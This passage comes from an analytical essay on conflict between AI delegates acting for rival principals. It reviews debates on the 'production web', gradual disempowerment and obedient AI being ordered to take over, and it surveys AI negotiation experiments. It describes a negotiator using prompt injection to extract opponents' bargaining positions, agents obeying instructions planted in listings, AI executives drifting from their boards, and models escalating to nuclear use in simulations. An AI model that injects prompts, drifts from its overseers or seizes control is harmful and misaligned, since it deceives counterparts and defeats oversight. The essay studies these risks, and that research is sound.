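A delegate can misunderstand how bad its principal would consider a particular war, or how the principal would like to think through a hard bargaining problem. Suppose a government tells its delegate to protect its share of the gas field "at any reasonable cost". The delegate may misjudge what the government considers reasonable. Or it may judge that correctly but fail to realise that ministers would have wanted a month to think before making any threat.

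A loyal AI has good reason to consult its principal before starting something irreversible, because the principal can catch its mistakes. If a delegate misjudges 20 percent of serious disputes and its principal catches 90 percent of those errors, 2 percent of serious disputes go wrong. But the principal may catch a smaller share of errors when the delegate makes more of them, because an emergency that makes the delegate more likely to err also leaves less time to ask.

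Clifton and colleagues describe several ways consultation could fail. By the time the dispute begins, an AI system may already have locked in a commitment, or an architecture that can't solve the problems of trust and private information. The ministers would then give a sensible answer that nobody could carry out.

A catastrophe might also leave the principal unable to answer. If a war has killed the ministers or cut off contact with them, the delegate will act on its own understanding of what they wanted, and nobody will be able to correct it.

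The third danger is harder to notice because the principal is alive and approves the action. An AI can unintentionally corrupt its principal's preferences, or the AI-assisted deliberation she relies on to decide how to bargain. For example, a delegate might brief a minister every morning for two years and inadvertently dwell on every slight by the neighbouring state. When it then asks whether to cut off the pipeline, she agrees, although the idea would have horrified her when she took office. Asking her just before acting doesn't reveal the error, which is why the definition refers back to the moment of deployment.

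The safeguard also depends on the delegate recognising when it should ask. A delegate that is confidently wrong about its rival may treat a high-stakes decision as routine and not ask.

Training can also cause conflict. Clifton and colleagues imagine developers who train two AI systems together and keep whichever earns the higher reward. If one scores 6 and the other 5, the second can win by raising its own score by 2 or by lowering its rival's by 2. Repeating this selection may produce systems that treat harming their counterparts as a goal in itself. That would be an alignment failure, but developers could make it less likely without solving alignment, by not rewarding systems for beating each other.

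This shows how loyal systems could fight without their principals' approval, but not how likely that is. Clifton and colleagues presented their work as an account of what is logically possible and said that the real disagreements are about probabilities. Their two conditions do give optimists a specific claim to defend, which is that at least one of the conditions will almost never hold.

### The production web

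In 2020, Critch argued that giving everyone a stronger individual agent might only move society faster in the direction it was already heading. In 2021, he wrote a story about how that could end in extinction.

In the story, companies buy AI management assistants, then use them to replace more and more of their staff. The companies closest to full automation negotiate faster and close more deals, so they come to trade mostly with one another. Automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities join up with factories whose robots can build nearly anything. Together they form what Critch calls a "production web", which can run without buying anything from outside.

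Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time they realise that the companies are working against human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too closely tied to people's basic needs for anyone to shut them down. The web gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

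Critch attributed the outcome to competitive pressure to produce, which would push events the same way whichever companies or AI systems took part. He called this a "robust agent-agnostic process". Strengthening any one participant doesn't weaken such a process and may help drive it.

Kosoy and Christiano both thought Critch had described a failure of ordinary alignment. Christiano asked why any company's AI would pursue production at the shareholders' expense if each AI served its company's shareholders. An aligned company would also automate fully and grow as fast as it could, but would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished.

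Kosoy gave the clearest version of the deferral argument. She granted that AI systems aligned with different users might still leave one another worse off, but said people could ask the first aligned systems to design more cooperative ones. She added that an uncooperative AI has a reason to make itself more cooperative if it thinks there is even a small chance that others will do the same. She found it plausible that solving single-system alignment would largely solve cooperation too, though she wanted more research on the question.

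### Why wouldn't the adviser warn them?

Christiano asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain to its board what was happening. The outcome is bad for everyone, including the AIs, so a loyal executive would want its board's help in avoiding it.

Critch answered that the AI executive might well give the warning. In his scenario, it meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes, and the board tells it to carry on regardless. Every board would like the others to stop cutting back on oversight, but none manages to arrange it.

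This has the same structure as the two owners' instructions. Telling the owners that they are about to make 8 instead of 11.1 doesn't change their payoffs, and an owner who acts on the warning when the other doesn't makes 7.1. A warning helps a principal who is missing information, but principals who already understand the trap need an agreement they can enforce.

Christiano did not accept that such an executive would be aligned. He saw an AI that keeps its board content from one decision to the next while drifting away from what the board really wants as a central example of what alignment research exists to prevent. He thought the same of an AI that would take its owner's property and return it only if she checked every day.

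Part of the dispute is about whether alignment comes in degrees. Critch thought it did, and that calling a nearly aligned system "aligned" was dangerous because small errors multiply. A system with a 99 percent chance of keeping to its board's wishes in each decision has a 37 percent chance of keeping to them through a hundred decisions if nobody corrects its mistakes. But a system that tries to stay aligned would look for its mistakes and report them, so errors need not accumulate. Another commenter suggested that the two men might disagree mainly about how much work the check-ins would take. A board that skips check-ins a small team could do in a few days has made a political choice, but if they take almost as much effort as training the system did, researchers have not really solved alignment.

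Christiano seems more convincing about how the story ends. Everyone dies only if the companies' systems stop responding to shareholders, and Critch's account of that stage relies on alignment having become much worse. Critch is more convincing about the middle of the story, where boards that understand the danger loosen their control because their rivals have done so.

Carl Shulman argued that governments would step in before an unregulated race killed everyone. If AI advisers told the leaders of a few major powers that they would die too, those leaders would have the motive and the means to stop the race, and their companies would have to comply. He pointed out that the United States had an economy of more than $20 trillion and China one of more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion, and that AI and computing were even more concentrated.

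That reply works best against competition between companies in one country, where somebody can make rules for all of them. Shulman was less sure about competition between countries. He thought the United States and China might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even if both had aligned advisers, but that they probably wouldn't. Critch put the chance of a race between cultures that ends in human extinction this century at 10 percent or more, and the chance that a single system takes over the world at about 3 percent. Neither Shulman nor Critch gave a calculation to support these judgements.

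Christiano expected reasonably aligned AI systems to face much the same coordination problems as people do, so he thought that improving how people and institutions coordinate today was generally more valuable than technical work on multi-agent learning. People often cooperate but also often fail to, so his expectation makes Critch's story less alarming and also weakens the hope that aligned AI will make coordination easy. He agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining.

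### Losing influence without losing a fight

The dispute resumed in 2025, when Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI seizing power. In a process they called gradual disempowerment, machines would outcompete people in work, decision-making, art and even companionship, and people would come to matter less in each.

Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that governments, markets and culture have served people largely because they depended on them. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has to keep those citizens reasonably healthy, educated and content. Suppose a general strike would cost a government 80 percent of its revenue. If most of its revenue later comes from taxes on AI companies, the same strike might cost it only 5 percent, and it could ignore the strikers. AI could also give the government more influence over what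 citizens think, making it harder for them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues concluded that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that this problem would not be existential if people solved single-system alignment. He expected people to ask their AI systems what would happen under different forms of government and to avoid any that would strip them of power. Shareholders, board members and voters would have AI to represent their interests and could vote for something else if things were going badly. He thought that even without coordination, each person's desire to keep their own power would be enough for at least some people to keep it.

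Kulveit answered that this overestimates how much control even powerful people have now. A prime minister or chief executive gets status and money from an institution and mostly serves its needs in return, often without noticing. He also asked who would be seeking the advice. He imagined an AI telling a citizen that only a sweeping reform of the government could save her from disempowerment, then declining to help her achieve it because that would be illegal.

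Another commenter imagined two competing teams, each with people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. He predicted that if only the more powerful team survives, it will be team A, whose people will no longer be in power.

Greenblatt thought that team B would lose almost nothing if its AI were aligned, because the AI could pursue power just as team A's does and still let its people decide in the end how to use that power. Team B does worse if alignment is still unsolved. He supposed that team B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and that it spends one month on safety work with a 50 percent chance of success. It then stays ahead in a third of cases, and the safety work succeeds in half of those, so its chance of winning with its people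 in charge falls from a half to a sixth. He attributed this loss to the team's failure to align its AI in time.

Greenblatt identified the main question as whether staying in control takes resources once or indefinitely. Suppose two firms start out equal and one gives up 10 percent of its resources to align its AI. If both then grow at the same rate, it stays at 90 percent of its rival's size. If instead the firms start out equal but one has to keep giving up resources, so that it grows by 27 percent a year while its rival grows by 30, it falls to about 79 percent of the rival's size after ten years and 31 percent after fifty. Greenblatt expected the sacrifice to be made once. His critics expected high-quality checks on AI to keep taking substantial resources, even if the AI is in fact perfectly aligned, because somebody has to establish that it is.

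He concluded only that humanity as a whole wouldn't lose control for this reason. He didn't deny that most people might soon be out of work, or that power might end up in few hands, and he said that a typical person shouldn't find his argument reassuring. He thought it quite plausible that more than half of all people would die in conflicts during the transition. Those outcomes also matter when deciding whether multi-agent problems can wait.

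*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI might handle hard problems so much better that handing decisions over would increase people's effective control. It also asks why people couldn't deal with such problems as they emerge.

Whether people can respond to a problem later depends on who notices it and what power they still have by then. If a city finds that its AI planner has neglected one district, the residents can vote out the council that bought it. If the council no longer needs their taxes or fears their votes, they will notice the neglect just as quickly but be able to do less about it. Gradual disempowerment would therefore take away people's ability to respond later, and a perfectly aligned adviser could tell the residents this without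 restoring that ability.

### Many principals, each with an obedient AI

The production web and gradual disempowerment both involve slow losses, but obedient AI might also lead to a sudden attack, since people with loyal AIs would still have conflicting interests. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that the systems would pursue their principals' conflicting aims too fast for any existing method of resolving disputes between people. It also argues that no AI could settle these disputes, because the other side would have no reason to accept its authority, so only democratic procedures could settle them.

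The point about speed is strong. If two delegates can escalate a dispute in an hour, a court that meets next month is no help. But the claim that only democratic procedures would work goes too far. Firms accept unelected private arbitrators as long as both sides agreed on them beforehand. Two governments could do the same with a jointly built AI of the kind Shulman proposed, though they would have to agree on it before they needed it.

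Seth Herd, who works on alignment, gave a bleaker account in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* He expected the people who run AI projects to build AI that follows their own orders, because they like power and because obedience is probably easier to achieve than good values. If no one stops others from building such AI, more people will control one. Sooner or later somebody will tell theirs to hide, improve itself and take over, and whoever attacks first will probably win.

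Herd thought the worst people were the most likely to give that order. A ruthless principal has fewer qualms about risking mass destruction than a decent one, who hesitates and hopes for peace.

The danger therefore grows with the number of principals. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance per year of ordering an attack, independently of the others. The chance that at least one orders an attack in a given year is then 8.6 percent with nine principals and 63 percent with a hundred. Herd noted that the world has so far survived with nine nuclear powers, and he thought a handful of governments with powerful AI might survive for a while too, but not indefinitely.

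He compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma that the parties play only once. This may be right for some principals and wrong for others. Suppose two principals each get 8 if neither attacks and 1 if both do, and if only one attacks, the victim gets 0. If the lone attacker gets 10, attacking is better whatever the other does. If she gets only 6, because she doesn't want to rule over ruins, she will hold back unless she thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to attack. Two principals of this second kind need only assurance that the other will hold back, like the two laboratories that would both slow down, and AI that helps them monitor each other could provide it. Such monitoring would help much less against a principal who wants to attack.

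A commenter saw a tension between Herd's claims that whoever attacks first probably wins and that the first people with such AI would struggle to prevent others from building it. If attacking first works, those first people could use that advantage to stop everyone else. Herd replied that such an act could succeed and still be dangerous and bloody, so decent people might put it off until it became bloodier still or somebody worse acted first.

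After the discussion, he changed his view and thought the first groups to control such AI would probably see the danger and try to stop its spread, even at some risk. He hoped they would declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits widely enough to win over other governments. He acknowledged that this was a hope, and that he knew of no strategy that would keep many such principals at peace.

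### Who wants the fight?

Better alignment does different things to these conflicts, depending on whether anyone wants them.

| Case | Who wants it | What a loyal adviser's warning could do |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler orders an attack she expects to win | She does | Little, if she already knows the cost to others |
| Two owners give aggressive instructions, or two boards cut back on oversight | Nobody wants the result, but each wants its own instruction | Explain the trap, but not release them from it |
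| A delegate misreads its rival or its principal | Nobody | Prevent the conflict, if the principal hears in time and can still act |

The deferral argument is most persuasive in the bottom row, because more capable AI should make fewer such mistakes and an AI research assistant can study them without taking sides. Clifton and colleagues aimed their technical proposals at these cases and set aside conflicts that come purely from what people want.

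The middle row fits awkwardly into their scheme. An owner who reflects carefully will still endorse the instruction to add 2 per unit, because it is her best choice whatever the other owner does, yet she would never have chosen a profit of 8. A delegate that understands her perfectly can't fix this by itself. It could tell her that a joint agreement is worth 4.5 more to each owner, and it could help to negotiate and verify one, so aligned AI may still be a large part of the answer. For this, both owners have to want the agreement, and the law has to allow it. (For two firms selling to the public it usually doesn't, and their customers should be glad.)

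In the top row, obedience can make matters worse. A ruler who orders an unprovoked attack today depends on thousands of officers, engineers and clerks, some of whom may refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. If AI systems replace them and do whatever she wants, she no longer needs to persuade anyone. Developers could build systems that refuse such orders, but then somebody other than the ruler has to decide which orders to refuse. Rival states would also have to trust that her systems would refuse them.

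## What experiments with AI negotiators show

Critch and Christiano argued mostly from theory about what AI delegates would do for rival principals. Since 2025, several research groups have had language models negotiate house prices, order dinner, sell ping-pong balls and manage simulated nuclear crises on someone's behalf. Their results bear on premise 2 of the deferral argument, that aligned AI will be much better than people at negotiation, and premise 4, that its principals will use it to cooperate.

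A negotiation can fail for several reasons. Suppose a delegate walks out of the talks over the gas field and its government gets nothing. The delegate may not have worked out that 40 percent is better than nothing, which is weak capability. It may have cared more about looking tough than about the gas, which is poor alignment. Or its government may have told it to accept nothing below 60 percent, in which case it faithfully followed a hostile instruction. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change either the model or the instructions while keeping the other fixed.

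### Deals that leave both sides better off

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, a competition reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. In it, 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which all ran on the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini. Every negotiator faced every other, in about 120,000 negotiations over a tenancy, a job offer and the sale of a chair. The chair negotiations were only about price, but the tenancy and job negotiations involved several issues, so both sides could gain if each gave way on what mattered less to it.

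Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Warm negotiators reached more deals. In the tenancy and job negotiations, they also earned more points and created more total value for the two sides. When a negotiation ended in a deal, though, warm negotiators got less from it and dominant ones got more. Warm negotiators still earned more overall because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal. As a hypothetical example, a negotiator who reaches a deal in 80 percent of negotiations and earns 5 points from each deal averages 4 points per negotiation, while one who reaches a deal in 60 percent and earns 6 points from each averages 3.6.

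The contestants wrote their own instructions, so the warm instructions may also have been better in other ways. The negotiators also met only once, which gave them no chance to build a reputation.

The best all-round entry told its negotiator to prepare in writing before the talks by setting its goals and walk-away point and considering what the other side might want. It reached a deal 81 percent of the time, and ranked in the 99th percentile for the value it created and the 93rd for the value it kept. This is good evidence that an AI delegate can increase the total value of a deal without giving away its principal's share.

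The entry that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means slipping text into a conversation that another AI mistakes for an instruction, to get opposing negotiators to reveal their bargaining positions. For example, if a landlord would accept a monthly rent of 900 and a tenant would pay 1,100, the tenant's delegate could extract the figure of 900 and refuse to pay more. Even if the landlord's delegate were completely loyal, she could get 100 a month less than if they had split the difference.

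A simulated market gives further evidence that AI can help. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent to each of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, and ran every experiment five times. The customers wanted particular dishes or building work, along with extras such as parking. A purchase that met all of a customer's requirements was worth twice the average price, and one that missed any of them was worth nothing. A diner who paid the average price of $10 for a meal gained $10 if the restaurant had the parking she needed and lost $10 if it didn't.

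Customers' agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the largest possible total gain for customers when they received a list of the three best matches. With an ordinary keyword search, the leading commercial models still did better than a simulated shopper who always bought the cheapest matching meal without knowing about the extras. The agents asked questions and learned things that the listings left out.

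But the agents hardly compared offers. They accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, so a business gained far more from answering quickly than from offering a better deal. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

Bansal and colleagues attribute such losses to mistakes rather than misaligned incentives. That is plausible, since they had instructed every customer's agent to get the best deal. But an agent that had learned in training to finish tasks quickly would behave the same way, and one could call that a failure of alignment. Bansal and colleagues also measured only the customers' gains, so the near-optimal result doesn't show that the businesses did well.

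In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, the employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then traded on the office messaging system without consulting them. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

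The trades were voluntary and left most people content, which makes them a small-scale example of the outcome described in premise 4. But the participants had volunteered to let their employer's AI trade with their colleagues for them. Anthropic also acknowledges that it didn't make the market especially competitive, and that agents trading for rival companies might face very different incentives.

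Each agent in the three experiments worked for one side, while an AI mediator works for everyone involved. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which in a 2024 study drafted statements that groups of people with differing opinions might all endorse. That is encouraging for the plan in which people choose the rules with advice from AI. But a statement can sometimes win wide support by leaving out the hardest point, whereas two states dividing a gas field have to settle who gets what.

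### When one side has the stronger model

A stronger AI negotiator can get a better deal for the person it represents at the other side's expense. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over real cars, electronic devices and homes. Only the price was negotiable, so any gain for one side was a loss for the other. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over 50 products with five budgets, which makes about 20,000 negotiations if every pairing covered every case.

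The experiment compared DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, with three weaker ones. When GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, the average price was 14 percent lower than when DeepSeek-R1 played both sides. When GPT-3.5 bought from DeepSeek-R1, it paid about 2 percent more. These comparisons cover only 39 cases that every pairing completed. The average price was over a million dollars, so the result mostly reflects home sales.

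A weaker delegate lowers the seller's profit by a larger percentage than it lowers the price. Suppose a car costs a dealer $8,000. If a strong delegate sells it for $10,000 and a weak one sells it for $8,600, the weak delegate's price is 14 percent lower, but the dealer's profit is 70 percent lower.

Weaker models also made errors. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model made by Alibaba, exceeded its budget about 12 percent of the time, despite instructions to reject such deals. Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the listed retail price, often after the seller asked for their budget and they revealed it. Other buyers kept pushing for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until the negotiation ran out of rounds.

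Hostile instructions can't explain why agents exceeded their budgets, because their principals had forbidden it. The most likely explanation is weak capability, since the weakest models did so most often. But OpenAI's o3, the best bargainer overall, exceeded its budget 2.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Zhu and colleagues deliberately avoided tuning their instructions, so users who wrote better ones might see fewer errors.

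Anthropic gives cleaner evidence about the effect of the model. It ran four versions of the market at once without its employees knowing. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in markets where the median price was $12. One Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

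People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. Some of these may have been new trades that benefited both sides, and others may have been trades that Haiku agents would otherwise have made, but the number of extra deals isn't enough to distinguish the two.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and gave an average of 4.05 to deals by Opus agents and 4.06 to deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. If this holds more widely, a principal's satisfaction is poor evidence that her delegate served her well, and a government would need another way to tell whether its rival's delegate was outnegotiating its own.

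Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect in Anthropic's market. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their higher initial asking prices accounted for nearly all of the difference. This seems to conflict with the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which dominant negotiators got more out of each deal. But their contestants had refined entire sets of instructions to win, while Anthropic's employees had only expressed a preference in an interview of less than ten minutes. With 69 participants, Anthropic could also have missed a modest effect.

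### Escalation under a deadline

The most alarming results come from a simulated nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intended action, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. They were free to depart from what they had announced, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

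At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. Nuclear threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it lost every time it faced another model and seldom went beyond threatening postures. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. Two of these ended in all-out nuclear war, which GPT-5.2 hadn't chosen, because the simulation included random accidents that could make an action more extreme than the model intended. Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose all-out war once.

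The rules and instructions account for some of this, because a delegate that faithfully follows instructions like these will escalate. The side that escalated further on a given turn gained territory at the other's expense, so no deal could benefit both. Payne also gave one of the two leaders a reputation for bravado and a high tolerance for risk, and in some scenarios he told the aggressor that its opportunity might not come again. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 cited that line as its reason to press ahead.

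The models themselves also mattered, because different models behaved very differently under the same brief. In a crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. When Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the same scenario, they escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear strike, and their game ended after 16 turns. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that a deadline could overcome this reluctance. He notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

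Each deadline also came with its own scenario, so the scenario may have caused some of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior. Payne compared the models with the historical record, not with people playing the same game, so it is hard to say how much of the escalation is specific to AI. He does cite a 2024 study of a simulated crisis between the United States and China, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

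### Whether more capable models cooperate more

A model that negotiates better isn't necessarily more cooperative. In a public-goods game, each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot, which grows and is split equally among all players. Suppose four players have $10 each and the pot doubles. If they all contribute everything, each ends up with $20, and if nobody contributes, each keeps $10. But if one player contributes nothing while the other three give everything, that player ends up with $25 and the others with $15. Players get back only 50 cents of each dollar they contribute, so a selfish player who thinks it through will contribute nothing.

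*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, become free-riders in games of this kind. A model that free-rides may still be aligned, because contributing nothing is the loyal choice if its principal wants it to earn as much as possible for her. This is the same trap that caught the two owners whose managers sold too much, and the better each delegate reasons, the more likely they all are to fall into it.

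Yet step-by-step reasoning helped both sides in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues. The difference may be that a negotiator gets nothing without the other side's consent, so thinking carefully about its own interests includes thinking about what the other side will accept. A player in a public-goods game can keep its $10 without anyone's consent. If this is right, more capable delegates should help most with bargaining problems, and least where each principal can gain by acting alone and nobody can enforce an agreement.

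Training also seems to matter. Payne describes an earlier tournament he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even when opponents took advantage of them, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. Cooperation did badly against hostile opponents, so the tournament doesn't show which behaviour would have served a principal best in general. But it does suggest that a developer's choices can change how readily a delegate cooperates, so a model's capability won't be enough to predict its behaviour.

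### From short games to trusted help

The experiments differ in how well they can separate weak capability, poor alignment and a hostile instruction.

| Experiment | What varied | What a bad outcome could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | The instructions | Hostile or poor instructions, or one model's trouble in carrying them out |
| Bansal and colleagues | The model and the search results | Weak capability, or a habit from training such as settling early |
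| Zhu and colleagues | The model and the budget | For a broken budget, weak capability or poor alignment |
| Anthropic | The model, at random | For a worse price, probably weak capability |
| Payne | The model and the scenario | Any of the three |

None of the models in the table is as capable as those OpenAI released in the autumn of 2026, and the deferral argument is about even more capable AI. The specific error rates are the least useful guide to the future. GPT-4o often followed instructions that businesses had planted in their descriptions, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never did. But some weaknesses may last longer, since even Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions.

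The advantage of having the stronger model is more likely to persist, because it depends on the gap between the two sides' models. If the tenant's delegate and the landlord's delegate both improve greatly, the side with the stronger one may still get the better rent. Giving everyone the same model would remove this advantage, but better AI doesn't by itself give everyone equal access to it.

The games also left out the tools that optimists rely on most. Payne's models could announce their intentions but couldn't prove them. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further once nuclear weapons were involved, so verifiable promises would have been useful to its opponents. The models' behaviour therefore doesn't show what delegates would do if they could inspect each other's code or jointly build a system to enforce a treaty. Successful trading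 in second-hand goods doesn't show that AI could build such a system either.

All of these experiments tested AI models as delegates, not as research assistants. A model that accepts the first offer for a bicycle might still find a flaw in a proof about bargaining. The results therefore count more against letting AI negotiate soon than against letting it do the research, and they are weak evidence of how good AI could eventually become at either.

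The lesson that carries over best is that testing a delegate without a deadline may not show whether it can be trusted under one. GPT-5.2 looked restrained until it faced a deadline. A government that tested a delegate in a year of unhurried talks over the gas field might learn very little about what the delegate would do in the last week before the right to drill expired.

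## Choosing a rule for combining many people's interests

A delegate that stays reliable in the last week of talks still needs to know which deal to aim for. It can't work out from loyalty to its own government how much weight to give the other government's wishes, and an AI mediator that serves both governments can't start work without such weights.

An AI system told to choose the fairest rule still needs a standard of fairness. Suppose a city council deciding between a metro line and extra buses gives its AI planner this instruction. If the planner uses the council's idea of fairness, the council has chosen the rule. If it asks the residents, those near the metro line will want to maximise average benefit and the others will want a vote, so the planner needs a rule for combining their views about rules. If it uses an idea of fairness it picked up in training, its developer has chosen the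 rule, perhaps by accident.

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the problem into three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). He argues that designers have to make all three at the start, though the resulting process can revise them later. Women in the United States, for example, first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

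Baum's example of standing is a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its passengers. They benefit from speed, while most of the environmental harm falls on everyone else. He cites a study in which such a car's energy use per mile varied by 13 percent depending on its programming. Even if the car serves its passengers perfectly, nobody has consulted the other people its driving affects.

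In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed leaving the matter to AI, in a scheme he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they were as intelligent as it is, and act on that. The aggregation rule would hardly matter if everyone's improved views agreed, but nobody knows whether they would. Somebody would also still have to decide whose views to improve and what counts as an improvement. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) conclude in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's moral judgements only moves the moral choice, often to somewhere harder to see, such as inside a trained model.

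### Two fair rules that disagree

Two parties who want to be fair can still disagree about what fairness requires. Economists have proposed several rules for dividing the gains from a deal, and the two best known start from what each party would get without the deal.

The Nash bargaining solution (1950) is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution (1975) gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain if the other gained nothing, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

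Suppose state A could use all the gas in the shared field, while state B's only pipeline can carry at most 60 percent of it. Each state's satisfaction is proportional to its share, neither can pay the other, and both get nothing without a deal. The Nash solution gives each state 50 percent, because 50 × 50 is 2,500 and every other division has a smaller product (60 × 40, for instance, is 2,400). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 62.5 percent and B 37.5 percent, so each state gets 62.5 percent of the most it could have had.

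A's delegate insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B's on the Nash rule. Their demands add up to 112.5, so the gas stays in the ground. Both delegates are loyal, and economists take both rules seriously.

Neither rule passes up an outcome that would be better for everyone, and under both, parties who swap positions also swap results. Neither rule's choice changes if a party multiplies all its scores by ten, so nobody has to compare A's satisfaction with B's. Each rule also has one property the other lacks.

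The Nash solution doesn't change when deals it would not have selected are removed. If B's pipeline could carry all the gas, both rules would give an equal split. Limiting the pipeline to 60 percent of the gas removes only deals that neither rule would have selected, yet Kalai–Smorodinsky then gives B 12.5 less. B's delegate can reasonably ask why its government should get less because it lost options it was never going to use.

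A's delegate can answer that the Nash solution sometimes makes a party worse off when its opportunities improve. Suppose two cities are planning a joint railway, and both get 0 without one. At first, the best plans lie on a straight line from (0, 100) to (75, 75) and another from there to (100, 0), where each pair lists the first city's payoff and then the second's. Cheaper tunnels then move the best plans to the straight line from (0, 100) to (100, 70). Whatever the first city gets, the second can now get at least as much as before. But the Nash solution moves from (75, 75) to (100, 70), so the second city loses 5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives each city about 77.

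Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, rejects both rules. His example is an arbitrator who must give one indivisible item to one of two people. Under both rules, she should toss a coin. But by the standard axioms of rational choice, a coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, so she can't prefer it to both. Peitler prefers relative utilitarianism, which scores each party from 0 for no deal to 1 for its best deal and maximises the sum of the scores. In the gas field, each percentage point adds 1/60 to B's score but only 1/100 to A's, so B gets 60% and A gets 40%. If B's delegate adopts this rule, the two demands add up to 122.5%.

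Many people would say the coin toss is better because it gives both claimants an equal chance. Peitler replies that an arbitrator may prefer a public toss if the claimants care about being treated alike, but has no reason to prefer a secret one. This dispute is about what fairness is, so both governments might still disagree even if an AI research assistant showed them what each rule implies in a thousand cases.

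Some designers have already picked a rule. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) uses the Nash solution as the standard for AI intermediaries in settings that range from supply contracts to diplomacy. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) argues that training alone can't reliably make AI bargain fairly, and that a separate mechanism should enforce the constraints whenever the system runs. Such a mechanism might well make a mediator more predictable. But if A and B bought a mediator built around the Nash solution because it was the best on the market, they would have settled their disagreement over 12.5 percent of the field without discussing it.

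### Agents with different ideas of fairness

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues tested what happens when separately trained agents follow different standards of this kind. They call it "normative disagreement" when agents were trained on incompatible welfare functions, which are formulas that score how good an outcome is for everyone together.

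Reasonable formulas can easily conflict, as one of their games shows. If both players choose the first option, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Maximising the total favours the first option, while helping the worse-off player favours the second. Maximising the product of their average payoffs favours tossing a coin to decide which option both choose, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average.

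In a more complicated game, two players move around a grid and collect coins. They can pick up a "cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Each can also pick up a "disagreement" coin of its own colour without the other's help. Always taking the cooperation coins gives the highest combined total, but a more equal result requires the disadvantaged player to take a disagreement coin now and then.

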